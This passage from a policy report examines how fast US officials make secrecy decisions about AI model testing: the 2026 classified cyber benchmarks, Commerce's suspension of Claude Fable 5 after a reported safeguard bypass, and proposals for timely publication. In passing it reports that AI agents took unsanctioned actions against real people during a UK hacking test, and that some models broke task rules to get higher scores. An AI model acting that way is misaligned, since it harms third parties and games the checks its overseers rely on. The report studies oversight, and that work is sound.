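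The government has published very little about how the process works in practice. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* lists 39 flaws disclosed in fiscal 2023, of which 29 were new cases and 10 had been withheld in earlier years. The appendix does not give the number withheld or the time each decision took. The intelligence agencies do not record how many of the disclosed flaws the makers repaired.

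Officials have said that the government discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews. At a rate of exactly 90%, it would have withheld about three of that year's new cases. The actual number of secret flaws could be higher, because the process exempts those that agencies buy under nondisclosure agreements or receive from foreign governments under certain arrangements. One critic quoted in Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* called the exemption for nondisclosure agreements problematic because such agreements are reportedly very common.

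The early history gives a stronger reason to doubt that agencies follow the written deadlines. According to Zetter, agencies failed to follow the first charter between 2010 and 2013. The NSA internally reviewed the software flaws it knew about, but cases did not reach the White House as they should have. The public learned of the process only in 2014, when the government denied reports that the NSA had secretly exploited Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software.

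Critics also object that only government agencies have a vote and that a president can change the charter without Congress. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist formerly at Microsoft, told Zetter that no reliable formula exists for judging how much harm a secret flaw might do. Even software makers often do not know how many medical devices or banking machines contain their code. Some quick decisions made to meet a deadline will therefore be poorly informed.

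The charter already appears to cover parts of some AI findings. If government testers used a model to discover a new flaw in a web browser, the flaw would be a vulnerability like any other, even if the model's score stayed secret. The exemption for nondisclosure agreements might apply, however, if the developer supplied the flaw under one.

The number of flaws could be a bigger problem. Anthropic reported that by May 2026, companies using its Mythos Preview had found more than ten thousand flaws in their own software. Aspen Digital cites this figure but cautions that Anthropic did not release the underlying data. Companies can repair most of these flaws without asking the government. But if 1% required a government decision, that would be about 100 cases, well over twice the number disclosed through the process in fiscal 2023.

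The executive order of June 2026 covered how agencies should benchmark models' ability to find flaws but not how the flaws should reach defenders, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). Six weeks later the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that uses frontier AI to identify and rank flaws and coordinate repairs. SecurityWeek's *Is Patching Dead?* describes Gold Eagle's partners as federal departments, open-source groups and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse could speed up repairs, but it does not settle who decides whether to disclose a flaw that an intelligence agency wants to keep secret.

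### The nuclear tests of Claude

In April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear warheads, began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with specialists trying to get the model to give dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

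Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* first made the tests public in November 2024, about seven months after they began. Anthropic had already released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June and an upgraded version under the same name in October. Claude 3 Sonnet was not the company's strongest model even when the tests began, because the company had released Claude 3 Opus alongside it in March.

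The NNSA moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot programme due to run through February 2025. Testing the newer model kept the work relevant, but Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet that February, so the testers were still trying to catch up.

The November announcement revealed which models the NNSA had tested and why, but not what it had found. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of the work, but planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organizations so that they could run their own tests. The public had no indication of when it would learn the original result.

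It is unclear how much of this delay a secrecy review caused. Officials may have classified the results, or the NNSA and Anthropic may have agreed to keep them private. Anthropic may also have waited until November to announce a more developed partnership. Even if a review delayed the announcement, Anthropic's cleared staff may have learned of problems during the tests.

In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it and the NNSA had developed a classifier, a program that separates worrying nuclear questions from harmless ones, with 96% accuracy in preliminary tests. This was 16 months after the first red-teaming, and the company had since released its Claude 4 models. The classifier was more useful than a score for Claude 3 Sonnet because it can screen conversations with new models too, so it did not go out of date as the score would. It also let Anthropic use some of the government's expertise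 without publishing the secrets behind it.

### What made the decisions quick or slow

The table compares the four cases. Its times are measured from different events, so they show what each process achieved but are not a strict ranking.

| Case | Who decided | Time | Main influence on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 papers | Advisory board, then the health department, with the journals' cooperation | 142 days from first advice to clearance | New evidence and expert meetings |
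| Fiat-Shamir order | Army requested it and the Patent Office imposed it; who prompted its removal is unconfirmed | 181 days to impose; removal within two days of calls to the NSA | Six-month limit, then outside pressure |
| Software flaws | Agencies together, or a board vote | 13 business days on paper if nobody objects | Written deadlines |
| Nuclear tests of Claude | NNSA and Anthropic, with their exact roles undisclosed | About seven months until the public knew of the tests; scores still private in November 2024 | No published deadline |

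Outside pressure produced the fastest documented decision. It worked because Shamir's colleagues already knew what the government was trying to hide and could explain why the order made no sense. Outsiders can't make that case about a classified score they have never heard of. The developer might know enough to object, but it may be reluctant to quarrel with an agency whose tests or contracts it wants. Public attention would also be hard to sustain because new models come out so often. In the eight months to mid-June 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released 12 models that each set a record for their company, roughly one every three weeks.

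Senior attention can settle a dispute quickly, but the result may be more secrecy, as when Inman overruled two of his own directorates to ask for a secrecy order on the voice scrambler. It also takes a lot of senior people's time. The bird-flu board's 18 voting members met for two days to consider two papers, and at the pace of those AI releases the board would have needed to meet about 17 times a year. Even then, it would often have lacked the evidence it needed when it met.

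Standing rules are the easiest to repeat, because staff can apply them without persuading a reporter or a director to take an interest. The Patent Office has screened applications under such rules for decades. The rules for software flaws also name the agencies that must respond, so nobody has to work out whom to ask each time.

Officials tend to use the time a rule gives them. The Patent Office imposed the Fiat-Shamir order on day 181 of a 184-day period. A three-week limit might have brought the same mistaken order sooner, or prompted the Army to ask for secrecy because it had no time to check. Rules also need someone to enforce them; agencies ignored the first software-flaw charter for years. Public pressure may be more useful for getting officials to follow a general rule than for getting secrecy lifted from one finding at a time.

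The type of question matters at least as much as the deadline. Officials could lift the Fiat-Shamir order quickly because the facts were simple, while the bird-flu board had to estimate what an unfamiliar virus could do and who might misuse it. If testers run the same unclassified hacking exercise on each new model, officials could decide in advance whether the testers may publish the scores. If a model does something no earlier model has done, such as helping to design a new kind of weapon, a panel of experts would probably still need to review it, which might reasonably take months.

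## Classified review of frontier models in the United States in 2026

In June 2026 the United States government began building a classified review for AI models that are unusually good at hacking. Officials designed it for models nearing release, so it tests whether secrecy processes can keep up more directly than reviews of memoirs or patents do. By early December, officials had roughly met the deadline for creating the review and had restricted one model three days after its release. No results from the classified tests were public.

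| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | 0 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5; the press reports that CAISI must stop publishing evaluations | 7 |
| 12 June | Commerce Department restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 10 |
| 26 June | Commerce eases the limits on Mythos 5; OpenAI announces a restricted release of GPT-5.6 | 24 |
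| 30 June | Commerce lifts the restrictions on both Anthropic models | 28 |
| 1 August | Deadline for the tests and the voluntary framework | 60 |
| 3 August | White House says the framework is final | 62 |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins releasing GPT-6 Astra | 93 |
| By 15 September | A lawsuit produces 132 heavily redacted pages | 105 |
| 8 November | The Associated Press reports that the centre has stopped publishing research | 159 |
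| 3 December | White House sets dates for companies' own safety checks | 184 |

### What the order set up

Trump called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation. The text he eventually signed, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to do two things.

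They had to develop a "classified benchmarking process", meaning secret tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model meets it after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can use it to ask whether a model still in development meets the threshold. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and help officials choose those partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives operators of critical infrastructure as an example of a trusted partner.

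Under this schedule, an official with access to the tests could have the result well before it went out of date. The 30-day window ends before the partners get the model, and the public may not get it until some time after that. If testers finish within the window, *S* (the time from the end of the test to supersession) includes all the time the model spends as its developer's best public release. That time alone is eight weeks at the median pace.

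However, the order sets no deadline for a decision about any particular model. The 60 days apply to building the system, and the 30 days limit the government's access. If the NSA has not decided by the end of that access window, nothing in the order makes the developer wait. The classification rules keep the finding secret by default, so a late decision could mean that the public gets the model without being warned about what the review found.

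Developers have no guaranteed date for receiving their results either. The agencies are to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director, but the phrase could refer to the decision about the threshold or the one about sharing. In a June letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) interprets it as including the decision about sharing.

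The section on frontier models also rules out using its provisions to create mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Agencies keep their powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

The Congressional Research Service warned that 30 days might be too short to identify the risks, and that the order did not make clear what resources the testing would have. The number of models may still be manageable. If each of the 12 record-setting models from the eight months to mid-June had spent 30 days in review, between one and two would have been in review at a time on average (360 days of review over about 250 days).

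The workload depends on how many models are reviewed. People familiar with the plans told Politico that the vetting would cover only American developers' top products, according to Semafor. But the NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency sought access to "all" models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If that meant four times as many models, testers would have about six in review at once, and a small team could easily fall behind.

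### The order to stop publishing

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, not all of which became public. On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it assessed.

Before then, CAISI had shown that it could publish an evaluation while the model was still current. DeepSeek released the weights of V4 Pro in April, and CAISI published its evaluation on 1 May. This is only one case, and CAISI didn't need permission to test weights that anyone could download.

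Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the National Cyber Director and the White House science office on 26 June. He supported the NSA's role but asked officials to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and help American companies avoid unsafe Chinese models.

Both evaluations that Budd cited were of DeepSeek's models. Public reports on American models were less certain even before June, because the government's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service. CAISI therefore might not have published a report on every new American model even without the June instruction.

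In November, the centre was still not publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader. The administration had hired and fired one director within days in April, and his replacement had resigned after a few months. The centre's annual budget was $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. With so few resources, it might have struggled to publish quickly even if it had been free to.

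One product of the centre's work became public in October, when Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark the two had built together. The government had chosen the subject. FedScoop reported that Scale found models answered most questions even when they recognized that the answers might be misused.

DualChem shows that the centre's work could still contribute to a public result, but Scale ran and published the tests itself. Scale's head of policy said that the government had to do the analysis and make the policy decisions. The administration may have treated chemistry differently from hacking, or a company's benchmark differently from a government report, but it has not explained which.

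### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June as a public version of its Mythos 5 model, with extra safeguards against misuse. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, it received a government directive to stop any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

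The directive followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* disputes that the report justified the directive. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, known flaws, and said other public models could find them without any bypass.

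The letter did not include specific details of the security concern. Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. If the problem was worse than that, safety staff would have needed more detail. Anthropic is not neutral about a ban on its own product, and because the government did not publish its evidence, outsiders could not tell whether the company was playing down the danger.

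The dispute arose even though the US government had early access to the model. In the weeks before the launch, the government, Britain's AISI, private organizations and Anthropic's own teams had together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. It is not public how much of that testing the government did, or whether its testers objected to the release.

#### The legal grounds

The Commerce Department relied on export law, so it did not have to classify anything. Its Bureau of Industry and Security can notify a company, in a confidential "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Like the Invention Secrecy Act, this power can apply to technology that the government does not own or control.

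Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. The letter cited two provisions, which the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines. The first, an export regulation, covers military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including China and Russia. But the letter applied to foreign nationals from every country and did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models would support. The second, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

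The harder legal question is whether using a chatbot counts as an export. Under the rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. The bureau has treated cloud computing, which works similarly, as a service outside these rules.

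Commerce could reply that a rival can train a copy of a model on large numbers of its answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But in a comparable case, the rules do not count sharing a finished program with a foreigner in the United States as this kind of export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay concludes that the legal basis was "novel and uncertain".

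The company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with less to decide.

#### Why the decision was fast

Commerce acted quickly partly because few people had to agree. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). An ordinary licence application also goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments.

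Kessler said the letter reflected "our evaluation of the risks" of spreading the model. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said another part of the department was responsible for that and pointed to CAISI. It remains unclear who evaluated the Amazon report, or how thoroughly.

The episode is evidence that the government can decide quickly, but it is also a warning about achieving that speed through limited review. One department could act within days because it had few procedural steps to complete, but its decision affected a product that, by Anthropic's account, reached hundreds of millions of people. A second agency might have caught an error or confirmed that the danger was real.

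The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June Commerce let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organizations the government had approved. Commerce removed the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

In return, Anthropic promised to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on standards for future models. Ghaffary and Eastland report these terms in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, citing a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lutnick also wrote on X that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The government had in effect required approval for this model, although the executive order said that its own framework imposed no such requirement.

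### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

The same concerns affected OpenAI's next model before its release. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said on 26 June that, at the government's request, GPT-5.6 Sol would first go only to partners the administration had approved. OpenAI agreed but objected to making this arrangement "the long-term default", according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026).

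The public accounts describe a request and do not mention a legal order. But Anthropic's two best models were still offline when OpenAI agreed, so refusing would have looked risky. Kessler later made the threat fairly plain when he told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in the June order.

The GPT-5.6 release resembled the framework's plan for trusted partners, even though the framework was not due for another five weeks. Both the release and the Fable 5 suspension show how officials improvised before the rules were ready.

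GPT-6 Astra is the only one of these models that came out after the framework was final. Altman said in early September that OpenAI had submitted it for review and called the process "productive". AFP reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that OpenAI began giving selected customers access on 3 September. The government has not disclosed what its testers found or whether the model crossed the classified threshold.

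### How long the government held each model

| Model | Restriction | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Export licence requirement | 12 June | 30 June | 18 days, or 19 until access returned |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Export licence requirement | 12 June | 26 June for approved organizations; 30 June in full | 14 days, then 4 more with partial access |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Request to limit release to approved partners | By 26 June | Unclear | At least 4 days |
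| GPT-6 Astra | Voluntary review | Not public | Presumably by 3 September | Unknown |

Sources differ on how long the Fable 5 suspension lasted, mostly because they use different endpoints. The legal restriction lasted 18 days, and customers waited 19 days. Either figure is about a third of the median time between a developer's successive best models, so the suspension took up a sizeable part of the time Fable 5 could be expected to be Anthropic's leading product.

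The length given for the GPT-5.6 restriction is a minimum, because the restriction was still in place when CNN reported on it on 30 June, four days after Altman's announcement.

If the review of Astra began after the White House declared the framework final on 3 August, it took at most 31 days before the first release. But OpenAI could have given testers the model earlier, under a draft of the framework or an existing agreement. OpenAI has not said that the review delayed Astra, and testers may have worked while the company was still preparing the launch.

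These figures measure how long the government delayed a model, whereas the reporting lag *R* measures how long people waited for a finding. The two can be very different. With Astra, the delay could have been zero days and OpenAI might have received the result immediately, but the public was still waiting for it three months after the release.

### A finished framework that stayed hidden

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final, two days after its Saturday deadline. The official gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House planned to discuss the framework with industry the next day. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed how the tests would measure models or when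 companies would start using the framework.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft of the rules that applied to them, so they knew roughly what the rules contained, while their customers, smaller competitors and independent researchers did not.

As of 10 September, the White House had not published the framework or indicated when it might. Neither the administration nor the companies had to release the results of a review or disclose that one had taken place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework.

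Protect Democracy, a non-profit legal group, asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. Hale (2026) covered the suit on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. By 15 September the White House science office had handed over 132 pages.

*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the office had redacted nearly everything of substance. Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, could learn little more than that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy said it would keep pressing for the framework and expected to agree soon on a schedule for further releases.

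This was a quick response by the usual standards of records requests, but the group still did not have the framework it had asked for. A deadline for answering requests does little for the public if officials can meet it with blacked-out pages.

### What is classified and what officials merely withhold

Much of this secrecy is unrelated to classification. The benchmarks and the threshold are classified, but the framework is not, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

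| Material | Status | What the public has |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber benchmarks and threshold | Classified | Only the fact that they exist |
| Voluntary framework | Unclassified but withheld | An outline from the executive order and the press |
| CAISI's evaluation reports | Publication stopped; no public sign that officials classified them all | Reports from before June |
| Commerce's letter to Anthropic | Confidential | Full text, from Bloomberg, after four days |
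| Companies taking part | No duty to disclose | What the companies choose to announce |
| Results for individual models | Probably classified, at least in part | Nothing |

The last status is an inference. A score from a classified test could reveal something about the threshold, especially if officials also announced whether the model had crossed it. A CAISI assessment that used unclassified questions would be easier to release.

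The order also allows confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure requirements to protect the models that developers share. If a report described how an unreleased model worked, the government might have to keep that part private even if no official had classified it. The developer could waive the protection, but it might not want to publicize an alarming score.

A faster declassification process could help release a classified test score, but it would not help release the framework, which is not classified. Officials could have published the framework on 3 August, but four months later there was still no public sign that they had.

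Agencies routinely publish documents with sensitive parts removed, and could have done so here if the framework contains sensitive details or refers to classified annexes. Withholding even a basic public version therefore looks like a policy choice, which a quicker secrecy review would not have changed.

### Models released without a public government test

At least six flagship models from three companies came out between June and early December without a published American government evaluation. They were Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and Gemini 4 Argon. This count excludes intermediate versions and models that only a few approved organizations could use. Including Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Carbon and Grok 4.7 would bring it to nine.

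Two government-linked publications from the autumn come close to being exceptions. GAO published its chatbot tests in November, but they covered older models. Scale tested about 30 models for DualChem, possibly including some of these, but that was a company's evaluation on a single subject.

The public could still get information from private testers. The security company Gray Swan compared the newest models on 17 measures, some developed with Nvidia. One was how often a model broke the rules of a task to get a better score. GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

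Such comparisons help businesses choose a model, and they weaken any claim that the public knew nothing about the new releases. But they are a poor substitute for a test informed by intelligence about real attackers. Private testers also cannot tell the public whether a model passed the NSA's threshold, because they don't know what the threshold is.

### The case for a private head start

The administration has said little in public to justify the secrecy, and the White House did not answer CBS News' repeated requests for comment. The administration's general aims are clearer. The June order presents cooperation with industry as an alternative to burdensome regulation, and Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

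The government has an obvious reason to classify the tests themselves. If foreign hackers knew which attacks the benchmarks covered, they could learn what the government was able to detect and what it would miss. Even Hickok (2026) recognizes this purpose in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, a highly critical essay.

The best argument for the wider arrangement came from Semafor's columnist, who said its real use was to give the government a head start on new capabilities, and that certifying safety for the public was never its main purpose. With a month's warning, officials could look for weaknesses in military networks before attackers had access to the same model. Intelligence agencies could also learn to use it for their own operations, and they would want to keep that knowledge private in any case.

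Other policies fit this interpretation. Three days after signing the order, Trump told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. If preparation is the goal, timeliness depends on when officials with access learn the result, and the 30-day window could work well.

The columnist also thought that the secret testing framework might contain much less than critics imagined, because nobody yet knows how to certify that a general-purpose model is safe, and companies know more about AI safety than the government does.

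Companies may also be more willing to take part if results are confidential. A developer that expected the press to report every bad score might share its model only when it was nearly finished, or share only the versions it was confident about. Under a voluntary system, officials could then find fewer problems in time for the developer to fix them.

These arguments are good reasons to protect test questions, attack methods and companies' trade secrets. They are weaker reasons to keep the framework's basic rules secret, because a foreign hacker would gain little from knowing how many days the government has to reach a decision. The government could publish that deadline, who receives the result and whether the developer can respond, and still keep its head start.

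Withholding the exact threshold is easier to defend than withholding the whole framework. If the threshold were public, a developer might train its model to score just below it, and a foreign government would know which models were worth stealing.

### The critics' case

Merve Hickok, who leads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objects that an intelligence agency will judge the most powerful models by a standard that almost nobody else can examine. Developers without security clearances may not know how their own models scored. Security staff at companies that run critical infrastructure may not know either, though they would have to deal with any attacks.

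The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives GAO no specific role. Congress can still ask for a briefing, and GAO can investigate agencies without a request from the President, though it has more difficulty auditing intelligence agencies. But if neither the government nor the company discloses that a review took place, a committee may not know that there is a worrying result to ask about.

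Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the review is fair. The NSA's director could apply a stricter threshold to a company that had angered the White House, and the company's customers would not know. This is not an accusation that the director has done so, but Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon for designating it a supply-chain risk when Commerce restricted Fable 5. A published standard would have made it easier to rule out a political motive.

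Members of both parties worried about company-by-company decisions. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that major policies were increasingly made through private letters instead of rules that applied to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement.

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, and wanted Congress to set up a transparent process based on technical facts. It argued that a standard as strict as the one applied to Fable 5 would stop nearly all new frontier releases. That prediction was probably too pessimistic, because officials approved the model within three weeks and several others followed, though companies could not have known this in June.

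The suspension may also have made foreign customers more cautious. The speed of the American decision was part of the problem for a foreign user of Fable 5, such as a hospital. Hickok argued that few overseas businesses would want to depend heavily on a model that could disappear overnight, and that few foreign governments would trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use.

Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the administration was framing model safety as a security matter that called for executive discretion and secrecy. He thought this overshadowed risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The June order supports part of his concern. Its benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so a model could fall below the NSA's threshold and still give dangerous advice about chemistry.

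People who want CAISSI closer to the White House reasonably argue that other agencies can easily ignore a small centre with no permanent director, and that access to the President's staff might bring it influence and money. Officials would then hear about its findings sooner. But the same staff could discourage it from publishing anything that embarrassed the administration or a friendly company.

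Outsiders cannot tell how timely the review is, because the government has not published when its tests ended or when anyone received the results. An NSA warning to OpenAI about a serious weakness in Astra would have been useful within a day, since OpenAI was best able to fix it, but would have lost much of its value after six weeks. Altman's description of the process as productive is consistent with either delay.

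### Where things stood in December

The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of the next Congress, and incoming committee leaders promised more oversight of AI companies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new bipartisan House caucus planned to use its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to respond quickly to AI incidents. Some members were reworking bills on testing and incident reporting.

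The administration focused on having companies check themselves. Six firms signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House in September. On 3 December officials met representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to set dates for carrying it out. The companies agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They also agreed to aim for independent board committees to review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

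The milestones in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) all concern the companies' own controls, and none is a date for publishing the framework or the government's test results.

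## Rules that could make secrecy decisions timely

Most of the delay in secrecy decisions comes from queues, from agencies that review a text one after another, and from deadlines that nobody enforces. Officials could change all of these, contrary to the fifth premise, that the government cannot make secrecy decisions faster. Six rules would each remove part of the delay, though some would do harm if officials adopted them carelessly. A separate proposal, for independent assessors, would add time in the hope of catching more errors.

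### Two official reports that took a week

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents in a British government hacking test took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Staff noticed the actions on 28 July. AISI published its account and a technical report on 4 August, according to RANE's *AI Agents Demonstrate Unsanctioned Deceptive Activity* (2026). In those seven days, AISI also warned GitHub, the software platform the agents had used, and contacted others affected.

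The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026, and UK AISI and the American government's CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* a week later, on 23 July. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that the White House had told CAISI about six weeks earlier to stop publishing assessments while agencies carried out the June executive order, so the halt evidently had at least one exception.

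Both cases were probably easy. The Kimi assessment was preliminary, and its estimate of the model's overall hacking ability relied on a single public benchmark. Moonshot also planned to publish the weights within days, so the governments had little to gain from withholding their findings. Neither report shows any sign of having contained classified material. Still, the cases show that officials who have their tests ready can test a model and write up the results within a week. If a similar report takes four months, most of that time goes to something other than testing.

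### A guide agreed before the test

Agencies could settle most secrecy questions before a test begins. They would write a classification guide for each kind of test, and an official with the authority to classify would approve it. When the results arrived, the testers would look up each part of the finding and mark it the same day. A guide for a hacking test might contain these entries, all invented:

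| Part of the finding | Marking | Secrecy ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Score, model version, test date, computing budget | Unclassified | |
| Test items | Unclassified, but not for publication | Testers retire the items |
| Attack method devised by government staff | Secret | Developer fixes the weakness, or after six months |
| Method lent by the developer | Company property | Developer agrees to publish |
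| Intelligence about real attackers | Same as the source | Same as the source |

The guide would remove the wait for an original classification decision, which can take 30 days when the testers lack the authority to make one. It would also remove most of the referral time, because the other agencies would already have given their views.

A guide alone would not get anything published, because an agency can withhold an unclassified text for as long as it likes, as the White House did with its testing framework. When the agencies approve the guide, they should also approve a report template with blanks for the numbers, and let the testers publish any report that fits it.

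Nobody can list in advance everything a new model might do, so the guide may omit the most important result. ISOO found faults in eight of the nine guides it examined in fiscal 2024, which suggests that agencies may struggle even with familiar subjects. Agencies could make the guide narrower and send anything outside its entries to a named panel, which would have, say, 21 days to decide. Testers would publish the rest in the meantime. Most results are not surprises. For example, four closed models had completed AISI's 32-step network attack by July, and a fifth completion would give little reason to debate secrecy again.

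A worse risk is that the agencies quickly agree to mark everything Secret, which would lead testers to make the wrong decision in minutes. The guide should list what is unclassified as carefully as what is secret, and someone outside the agencies' security offices should check it every few months.

### A public score with secret questions

In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers never see. NIST (2026) plans a public leaderboard that gives each model's name, dataset, task, scores and margin of uncertainty. The data stays inside NIST's closed testing system, which keeps it out of training sets and lets organisations contribute data they would not want to publish.

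The same arrangement could speed up a secrecy decision because reviewers would check a row of numbers and a short description of the task instead of hundreds of questions and pages of model output.

AITE is a precedent for the format only. It launched with three tests and results from one model. Its first tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). NIST eventually wants to handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive government material that is not classified. It also plans to test models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows, but a programme for dangerous capabilities would need to test the strongest models first.

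Even a bare score could reveal something about a secret test. Suppose an adversary knows a test's *n* questions and a model's answers, but not the answer key. The total score has n + 1 possible values, so it can reveal at most this many bits (one bit settles one yes-or-no question):

log₂(n + 1)

A total score on 100 questions can reveal at most 6.7 bits of information about the answer key, while a table showing which answers were right could reveal up to 100 bits. Each further score can reveal more, so someone who submitted dozens of slightly different models might gradually work out the key. The testers could prevent this by limiting submissions and rounding the scores.

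A score might also help an attacker choose a model. This matters little once the model is on sale, because the attacker can try it or run public tests on it. The testers could withhold the score until launch day. They could also publish a group average, as the text of the Kimi assessment did: the most cyber-capable American models reached an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps.

Outsiders still couldn't check whether secret questions measured what the testers claimed. A description of the task, a human comparison and a few retired questions would help, but would be a poor substitute for the full test. For most readers, a score published this month with incomplete documentation is probably more useful than a fully documented one next year.

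### Reviewers in the test team

An agency could send a reviewer to work alongside the testers. The reviewer would read the test plan, see the results as they came in and point out sensitive passages while the authors were still writing. On the last day, the reviewer would need to read only what had changed.

Keeping a reviewer free of other work would mostly save time in the queue. By the earlier queueing formula, a text that needs two days of attention spends 40 working days in an office running at 95% of capacity. A reviewer with no other work could finish it in about two. However, that reviewer would sometimes have nothing to do, which a manager short of staff may find hard to defend.

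Part of the arrangement already exists. Evaluators from several agencies can join CAISI's tests, as Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. But an evaluator may not be able to approve a publication. If the reviewer has to send every hard question back to headquarters, the text will have to wait there again, so the home agency would have to delegate the decision in writing.

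Reviewers who spend weeks with a team may start to share its enthusiasm and miss a secret. A reviewer from an intelligence agency could also steer the team away from questions that might embarrass the agency. Rotating reviewers would help with both problems. A second office could also check a sample of decisions after publication, so the check wouldn't delay it.

### Independent assessors

The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, has proposed adding a step. Its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under the June order the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside can catch a technical error.

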